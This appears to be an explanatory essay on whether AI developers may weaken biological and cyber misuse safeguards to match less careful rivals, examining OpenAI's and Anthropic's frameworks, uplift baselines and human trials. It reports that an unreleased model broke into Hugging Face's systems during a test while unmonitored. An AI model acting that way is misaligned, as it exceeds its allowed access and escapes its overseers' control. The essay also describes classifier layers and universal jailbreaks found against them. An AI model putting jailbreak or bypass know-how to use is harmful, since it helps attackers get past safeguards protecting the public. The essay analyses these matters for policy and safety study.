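# Relaxing safeguards against catastrophic AI misuse to match less careful rivals

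## What misuse safeguards are and what relaxing them would mean

Companies that build advanced AI models limit what people can do with them. The strictest limits concern catastrophic misuse, where a user wants help with a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a large cyberattack. Deployment safeguards are the measures that enforce these limits when a model is in use. They cost money and hinder some legitimate work, and a company that has them competes with companies that may not have them. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew immediate criticism.

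Suppose a company sells a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known biological weapon. To prevent this, the company runs classifiers, which are separate models that read users' inputs or the main model's outputs and block dangerous content. A rival then releases a model of about the same ability without biological classifiers. The rival's model might instead be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or alter them without the developer's safeguards. University biologists, tired of having their questions blocked, start moving to the rival. Someone on the commercial side asks the safety team to switch the classifiers off, arguing that a would-be attacker can now get the same help elsewhere.

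Relaxing safeguards would be technically easy, because classifiers sit outside the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a mid-2026 OpenAI model with its biological content filters turned off to probe what the model itself could do.

### What a request passes through

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the layers of protection in enough detail to follow one request through them. Suppose a user wants help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The card lists this as dual-use work, meaning that a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker might need the same answer.

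The company checks the account first. A banned user gets no access, an ordinary user gets the standard safeguards, and a vetted laboratory may get trusted access, which loosens some restrictions. These checks catch known offenders and people who cannot show a legitimate reason for sensitive work, but they do little against an unknown user with a clean record.

Next, a classifier checks the request. OpenAI uses a fast model to check only whether a conversation touches one of the dangerous subjects, then a slower reasoning model to compare the flagged content with a list of threats and block whatever is too risky. Input classifiers work best on requests whose wording is plainly dangerous. A blocked request can still get a response. When a biology classifier flags a request to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to a second model with weaker biological abilities, according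 to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain kinds of help. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, responded safely to 94.3 percent of the severe biological prompts without a classifier. An output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop a dangerous reply to a request that looked innocent. OpenAI has added a version that monitors the model's internal activity. When it detects suspicious patterns, the system pauses the text until a second check clears or blocks it.

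The last safeguard is monitoring, which checks whole accounts, or groups of accounts, for patterns that no single message reveals. Anthropic argues in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that stopping coordinated misuse takes more than blocking individual outputs and can require an investigation across many users. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The weakness of monitoring is that the model may already have answered by the time misuse is detected.

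How much protection a company loses by removing one layer depends on whether the others would have caught the same requests. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two will not share blind spots. The classifiers' results show that two checks can miss many of the same cases. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, OpenAI's system caught 87.7 percent when judging prompts, 89.7 percent when judging answers and 94.8 percent overall. If the overall figure counts every case that either check caught, two checks with unrelated failures would have caught almost 99 percent together. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9, 79.8 and 80.6 percent, so judging prompts as well as answers added less than one percentage point.

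Determined users also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests without redesign. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its tests, often within hours, though it had inside information that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it heard about, and the institute expects to find more. For biological safeguards, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker against threats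 for which a small amount of guidance is enough. Relaxing a safeguard therefore weakens an imperfect obstacle that takes attackers time and effort to overcome and raises their chance of discovery.

### Catastrophic misuse, uplift and risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest risks, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, the worst case is a lethal, easily spread agent that could kill millions. The policy also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI considers their potential severity lower and concentrates its testing on biology. In cybersecurity, the danger is either a novel attack on military or industrial systems, or familiar attacks that a model automates until defenders cannot keep up.

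Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology when it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It crosses the "Critical" threshold when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process through connected tools with no human involved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws similar lines. A model crosses its higher threshold when a well-funded team can use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have had to recruit. In cybersecurity, a model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path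 to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross this threshold.

All these thresholds depend on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. Uplift is measured against a baseline, the tools that the attacker is assumed to have already. The choice of baseline determines whether a rival's release can change a model's uplift. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and for its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 changes neither comparison. But Anthropic's post on Fable 5's safeguards describes uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. By that standard, a rival can immediately reduce a model's uplift by offering the same help.

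The word "risk" is ambiguous in the same way. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses with its safeguards in place, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is what a model or decision adds to the risk that other available models and tools already pose. As an invented example, suppose an unguarded model would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point if no other model existed. If a second, equally capable unguarded model is released while the first is on sale, and every attacker needs only one of them, the second has an absolute risk of one percentage point but a marginal risk near zero.

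Cumulative risk is the total risk from many models and decisions, including those that each add little. Suppose the second model does add a tenth of a point of risk because it is cheaper or reaches more people. Ten decisions that each added that much would add a full point, although each looked minor to the company that made it.

### What counts as relaxing a safeguard

A developer that wants looser safeguards has several ways to get them, and most stop well short of switching anything off.

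- It can raise the blocking threshold, the degree of suspicion at which a classifier or the model itself steps in. The line is adjustable: according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The same kind of control could move the other way.
- It can cover fewer topics. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that users could now search for software vulnerabilities with the model, while the development of exploits (working attacks on those vulnerabilities) stayed off limits.
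- It can exempt more people. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists and security teams to apply for advanced capabilities through verification programs. Easier vetting would widen that group without any change to the classifiers.
- It can monitor less, by reviewing fewer accounts or by reacting more slowly to the ones it flags.
- It can remove a layer, for everyone or for one channel. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap of about 133 million exchanges involving some 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

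A company would also make some of these changes to repair a safeguard that blocks harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology because a broad classifier was quicker to build than a precise one. Even the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with outside experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

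That was a correction, justified because the requests were harmless. It would have been just as sound if Anthropic had no competitors. When a developer relaxes a safeguard to match a rival, the requests are as dangerous as before, and only the rival's product has changed.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a correction from a relaxation, because a correction can also weaken protection. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1 percent of benign biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, down from about 8 percent for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to severe prompts also fell, from 95.8 to 94.3 percent. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to describe a relaxation as a correction. A useful check is to ask the company which harmless requests the old setting blocked and how many dangerous ones the new setting lets through.

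### Core and relaxable safeguards

A core safeguard is one that a policy keeps in place whatever rivals do. Anthropic's biological and chemical protections are an example, since the company plans to maintain or improve them whatever other developers do. A relaxable safeguard is one that a policy allows the developer to lower in response to rivals. The provision that allows this can be called a competitor-conditional clause, and OpenAI's framework contains one, with conditions attached. The policy, not the technology, determines which kind a safeguard is, so the same classifier could be core at one company and relaxable at another, or core for biology and relaxable for cybersecurity within a single company.

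The argument for letting developers relax safeguards is that a safeguard is worth keeping only if it reduces the danger to the world as a whole. If an equally capable model is available without protection, a blocked attacker can switch to it. The careful developer's classifier then prevents little harm, but it still costs money and turns away scientists and security staff. Those customers may leave for the careless rival, which then earns more and gains more influence over the industry. Anthropic makes a related argument about pausing development, though it does not apply it to its own classifiers. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

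Those who favor keeping safeguards doubt that attackers switch models so easily. The substitution rate, the share of blocked attackers who would move to a rival's model and continue, may be well below 100 percent because some people give up, some never learn that the other model exists, and some find it worse at their task. A developer that keeps monitoring its accounts can also spot a plot and warn the authorities. If each company may drop its protections once another has done so, a single careless release can weaken safeguards across the industry, and every company after the first can truthfully call its own contribution small. Keeping safeguards also leaves fewer unguarded models if the careless rival later adds protections or withdraws its product.

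## What companies' published frameworks allow and what companies have done

Whether a company may switch off its biological classifiers after a rival's release depends first on what it has promised. The large developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle their models' most dangerous abilities. They rewrite them often, so a reader has to start by finding the version in force.

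OpenAI's latest published *Preparedness Framework* appears to be the second version, dated April 15, 2025. In an August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described most of the document as dating from December 2023, when the first version came out. The permission to respond to rivals was added in the 2025 update.

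Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, took effect on July 8. Anthropic has also reversed part of the position on rivals that it took in the 2024 text.

A reader with the right version of a framework can find the sentence that governs a particular safeguard and check what would allow the company to relax it. If a rival's conduct would, the safeguard is relaxable rather than core. Often, though, the company only recommends a measure to the whole industry, sets itself a goal or doesn't address the subject, so it can lower the safeguard without breaking a written promise.

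### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI deals with rivals directly in section 4.3 of its framework. The section covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not put comparable safeguards on it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
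- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

This adjustment is narrower than a general license to match competitors. It has to stay within one capability area, so a rival's careless biology release would not justify weaker cyber safeguards. A model that a rival has built but not released should not justify much either. Outside attackers cannot use that model, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would give them help they did not have before, which the condition on overall risk should rule out.

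OpenAI's conditions vary in strength. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has announced a change. If a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would fulfill the promise to stay more protective than that rival, and the promise requires less whenever a rival weakens its safeguards. Most of the protection therefore depends on the judgment that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully" or explain how it would measure the change.

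OpenAI also makes that judgment itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to.

Fortune reported that under the 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the earlier policy, the company would release nothing above "medium" risk. The update's clause on rivals does cover Critical models, but when a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so it would have to write that standard before it could lower it.

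### How rivals can matter without the clause

A rival's model can also influence OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously, through the company's assessment of its own safeguards. Before releasing a High-capability model, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under section 4.2, it weighs the model's abilities, the severity of the threat, the strength of the protections, and the baseline risk from other deployments. It estimates that baseline by reviewing other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those developers protect them.

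Suppose OpenAI's classifier stops nine in ten dangerous requests in testing, and the group would normally ask for better. A rival is selling an equally capable model with no classifier. The group could reason that most attackers who get past OpenAI's classifier could have got the same help from the rival, and conclude that nine in ten is enough. OpenAI would not have adjusted a requirement, so it would not have to announce a change or show that it was still more protective than the rival.

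This provision has a respectable rationale, since a safety team that ignored every other model on the market would misjudge how much its own safeguards achieve. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold, though it may redact both. An attentive outsider might therefore notice that OpenAI had taken rivals into account, but the company has no duty to point this out. That makes it harder to tell whether OpenAI has relaxed a safeguard under section 4.2 than under the clause that drew the headlines.

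OpenAI's threshold for biology has a fixed baseline, so a rival's model can change how much protection a High model needs but not whether a model counts as High.

OpenAI makes further promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document has no clause that depends on what competitors do. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose risk after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The document also defines harm much more broadly than the *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

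A relaxation that OpenAI could defend under one document might therefore break a commitment it made in the other. This protection is incomplete, because the company decides what counts as acceptable and uses market analyses as a source for its risk assessments. Still, anyone at OpenAI who proposed lowering a biological safeguard would have to satisfy both documents.

### Anthropic's move from a footnote to a company plan

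A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote was looser than OpenAI's later clause on competitors because it also applied when a rival was only approaching the threshold, and because Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

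Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic explains the change by contrasting it with the previous policy, which it describes as a commitment to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Given the footnote, that description overstates the earlier commitment.

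Anthropic's company plan sets a minimum for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, the system it built to resist jailbreaks. It will also keep access controls for trusted users, bug bounties and other work to find new attacks. The specific measures may change as long as their replacements are at least as strong. Anthropic could therefore replace one classifier with another, but it could not switch its classifiers off to match a rival that had none.

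Anthropic's commitments are weaker beyond that minimum. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but gives no guarantee. For novel weapons, it will extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses. A stricter standard, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards, is only a recommendation to the industry.

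The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not include cyberattacks. Its four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic does restrict cyber misuse, for example by blocking exploit development, and it notes that its other policies address risks this policy does not cover. But nothing in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would stop the company from lowering a cyber safeguard to match a competitor.

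The current texts of the two companies compare as follows:

| Policy text | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Relaxable, on three conditions | Relaxable, on the same conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Core, at the level of existing protections | No row in the threshold table, so no stated tier |

### What Anthropic must do when rivals drive a decision

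Anthropic still takes rivals into account, but now does so when deciding whether to go ahead with a model at all. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections it has in place. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry but still want to proceed, partly because its own marginal contribution is small. In that case, Anthropic must use the report to compare its abilities and protections with those of competitors, explain how that comparison affected its conclusion, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

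Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose some of the company's directors.

The extra analysis applies when Anthropic relies "partly" on marginal risk, but the extra approval applies only when marginal risk plays a "major role", so a decision that relies moderately on rivals' conduct could go through with the signatures of two executives. The approval also applies to the periodic report, which Anthropic does not publish for each new model. Even so, Anthropic must make any argument based on its rivals' conduct in writing and, in the clearest cases, present it to people who do not run the business day to day. OpenAI's clause requires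 a public acknowledgment but no approval of this kind.

The commitments in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", all call for delay or stronger safeguards, and none permits relaxing them. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, meaning one that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

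The appendix does not cover a case where one competitor is careless and the rest are careful. Anthropic promises to match strong safety measures only if all relevant competitors have them, so a single careless company would release Anthropic from that promise. The minimum chemical and biological safeguards would still apply, because they do not depend on the appendix.

Anthropic can change that floor by amending the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the Board can approve it after consulting the Trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. The company amended version 3 four times in its first five months. Some amendments added oversight. Since April 2026, for example, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Earlier changes to the policy reduced the company's obligations.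 In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below.

None of these changes required a clause about rivals. A company can loosen a core safeguard by amending its policy, so it also matters who can change the text, how quickly, and whether outsiders will find out. Anthropic records its amendments in a public changelog, which would make a retreat on biological safeguards hard to hide. Changes in practice may take longer to become public. If Anthropic departs from the protections described in a Risk Report, it will generally disclose this in a later report, possibly months afterward.

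### Other ways of letting rivals in

Three other developers' texts from 2025 show how differently companies can write such a rule, though the companies may have revised them since. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause because it makes the whole approach conditional and does not list conditions for a particular change.

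Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another available model could enable the same attack, Meta's model would not reach that level. Meta would then have had no need to relax the level's requirements, because they would never have applied.

xAI took a simpler approach in its framework of August 2025, with a numerical limit: its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. A limit of that kind makes no reference to what competitors do. It is easy to check, but it depends heavily on which queries the company chooses to restrict.

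### The reception of the clauses

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included an exception for careless rivals when it first proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under that proposal, a developer could depart from its limits if it believed less careful companies were pushing ahead regardless, provided it was open about the danger. OpenAI's requirement of a public acknowledgment and Anthropic's requirement to describe its advocacy follow the same approach, in which a company that uses the exception must warn others of the danger.

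Critics of OpenAI's 2025 update objected to more than the clause on rivals. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments closely, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves questions open about the level of assurance. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. If a company has never fixed how strong a safeguard must be, it has little need for a special clause on rivals in order to weaken that safeguard.

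In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported that month. The physicist Max Tegmark was among the signers. The organizers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause when it rewrote its framework in February.

That criticism fairly describes what happened to the pause commitments, but it does not apply to misuse safeguards. On whether a company can switch off a biological classifier because of a competitor's conduct, the newer policy is stricter than the one with the 2024 footnote.

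Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. That argument is weaker for classifiers. A developer that stops training for a year may lose its place at the frontier and its influence over how others behave, while one that keeps its biological classifiers remains competitive, even though it loses some customers and annoys others. Anthropic's policy follows this distinction, at least for chemical and biological weapons.

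### Whether any company has used such a clause

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly invoked a clause about competitors' conduct to weaken its misuse safeguards. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because the clause requires the company to acknowledge any use. It is weaker evidence about decisions under section 4.2, which rivals can influence without any announcement, and about Anthropic's cyber safeguards, which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not list.

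Two decisions from the second half of 2026 show how the companies behaved when misuse safeguards stood between a powerful model and its release.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. In an earlier incident that did not involve Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

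OpenAI then paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file. In another evaluation, it had found and used two previously unreported software flaws. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

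OpenAI publicly justified releasing Astra by pointing to the model's own safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations. It limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its trusted access program for defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests in which half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognize familiar attacks. OpenAI ran those tests without its classifiers, so they measure only one layer of protection.

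In its September 1 statement, OpenAI claimed that its safeguards were good enough in absolute terms, and it tightened them as the model's abilities grew. It did not argue that a rival's model already offered the same help. A competitor-conditional clause permits a company to do the opposite and relax its safeguards to match a less careful rival.

The process is easier to criticize. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it does not appear to have published an update before Astra's release. It announced that it needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework, and two weeks later it declared the safeguards sufficient under that framework. The framework also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, but the company halted parts of the work and allowed others to continue under stricter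 controls.

OpenAI said in its September 1 statement that the safeguards had to robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But the company defined this standard, built the protections and judged the result within about four weeks. Stein-Perlman had identified this gap, and OpenAI filled it under pressure because it had a model nearly ready to sell.

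Later changes to Astra will also need watching. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and it plans to adjust them so that they interrupt legitimate work less often. Such an adjustment could be an ordinary correction, but it could also include an unstated response to competitors, since OpenAI could justify it without mentioning them.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

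On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment. Only the release pause concerns what outside users might do with a model.

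Anthropic's pause is good evidence that competition does not always lead companies to weaken misuse safeguards. The company held back new products even though OpenAI, a direct competitor, had released an updated Astra that same month. A company that believed its filters made no difference while others sold powerful models would have had little reason to wait for better filters.

The pause is weaker evidence about the situation that competitor-conditional clauses are meant for, because Anthropic's most visible competitor had put substantial safeguards on its model. It does not show what Anthropic would do if an equally capable model were freely available with no safeguards and Anthropic were losing customers to it month after month.

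Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not clearly require the pause. The delays promised in Appendix A apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all of its relevant competitors have strong protections. Since April 2026, however, Anthropic has stated explicitly in the policy that it may hold back a model in other circumstances. It used that freedom for the pause, and it can decide for itself when the filters have improved enough.

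## Checking whether a rival's model already gives the same help

A manager who argues that attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model is making four claims: that the model is as good as the company's at the dangerous task, that its safeguards are weaker in practice, that the attackers the company worries about can get access to it, and that they will keep that access for as long as the company's own safeguard stays relaxed.

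The argument fails if any of these four claims is false. If a company is 80 percent sure of each and the claims are independent, it can be only 41 percent sure that all four are true. In practice the claims are partly linked, because releasing a model's weights makes weak safeguards, easy access and permanence more likely. But releasing the weights doesn't show that the model is as capable as the company's own, and a company can easily assume that it is when the two models have similar overall scores.

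### How the baseline decides the answer

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons use fixed baselines: the tools of 2021 and the best AI models of 2023, respectively. Amazon's baseline moves with time. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) explains that a model crosses the threshold if its instruction gives a non-expert material uplift beyond public tools or research, enough to produce and use a weapon reliably. The developers of Beam, an open model, went further and tested it against twelve rival open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risk as limited.

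These choices can change the result completely. In the invented example below, 40 of every 1,000 attackers who use a company's model succeed.

| What attackers would use otherwise | Successes per 1,000 without the company's model | Successes the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10 | 30 |
| Today's internet, without AI | 12 | 28 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 15 | 25 |
| Best rival model | 38 | 2 |

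Compared with the tools of 2021, the model quadruples the number of successful attacks. Compared with the best rival, it adds about 5 percent.

A fixed baseline is the better choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards at all. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. If the company compared each model only with the latest competitor, it could reach a very dangerous model through a series of releases that each looked harmless. The best-rival baseline is for judging whether a particular safeguard is preventing harm now. A competitor-conditional clause depends on that narrower judgment, so the comparison is legitimate there, but only if the rival's model passes all four checks. If attackers cannot reach the rival's model, for example, the 38 successes in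 the last row would not happen.

Amazon's wording could support either approach. A free open-weight model is arguably a public tool. If Amazon counts it as one, the baseline rises with every better open release, and "beyond public tools" comes to mean "beyond the best open rival". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also measures uplift against public tools, but it requires testers to specify what the baseline includes, along with the attackers, the types of attack, the scoring and the rule for deciding whether an effect is material. A company that settles these points after seeing the results can usually choose them to get the answer it wants.

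### What trials with people have found

Developers estimate misuse risk with automated tests, expert probing and uplift trials, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Uplift trials come closest to directly measuring how much AI models help, because they compare people who attempt a task with the models to people who attempt it without them.

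The most informative trial in biology took place in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

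Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant difference in how often people with and without AI models completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The models seem to have helped with the intermediate work. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a modest hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

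The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI models and 40 percent with them, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This trial gives a company some evidence it could cite that its biological safeguards protect very little when beginners use models from mid-2025. The trial is much weaker evidence about models released more than a year later, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. They studied only beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about how much a model would help experts or well-funded teams. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

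The trial also doesn't show how much one company's model helps someone who already has a rival's, which is the question that matters most in deciding whether to relax safeguards. One group could use three companies' models at once and the comparison group had none, so the result is an estimate of the models' combined effect.

Computer-based trials have the same limitation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with science and programming experience worked on longer coding tasks, typically one each. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes trials of this kind as giving one group several leading models and the other ordinary internet search.

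A trial comparing two similar models directly would have to be enormous. In the invented example above, the rival's model leads to 38 successes per 1,000 attackers and the company's model to 40. Researchers would need about 150,000 people in each group to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards. So a company that claims two models give the same uplift will almost always have inferred it from tests of the models themselves.

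### How far rivals' models trail

The rival model with weak safeguards is often open-weight, and the strongest open-weight models come from China. Government testers in the United States and Britain have compared several of them with the leading closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, so the model was less likely to have seen those questions in training. A company should therefore not accept a rival's own benchmark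 results as proof that the rival has caught up.

The overall gap is eight months, but it varies widely by subject. On CAISI's cyber test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. On a test of expert scientific reasoning that includes biology, DeepSeek scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The overall gap would therefore exaggerate DeepSeek's weakness in science and understate it in cybersecurity. The science test does not measure help with weapons, but the contrast is a good reason to compare models on the specific danger a safeguard addresses.

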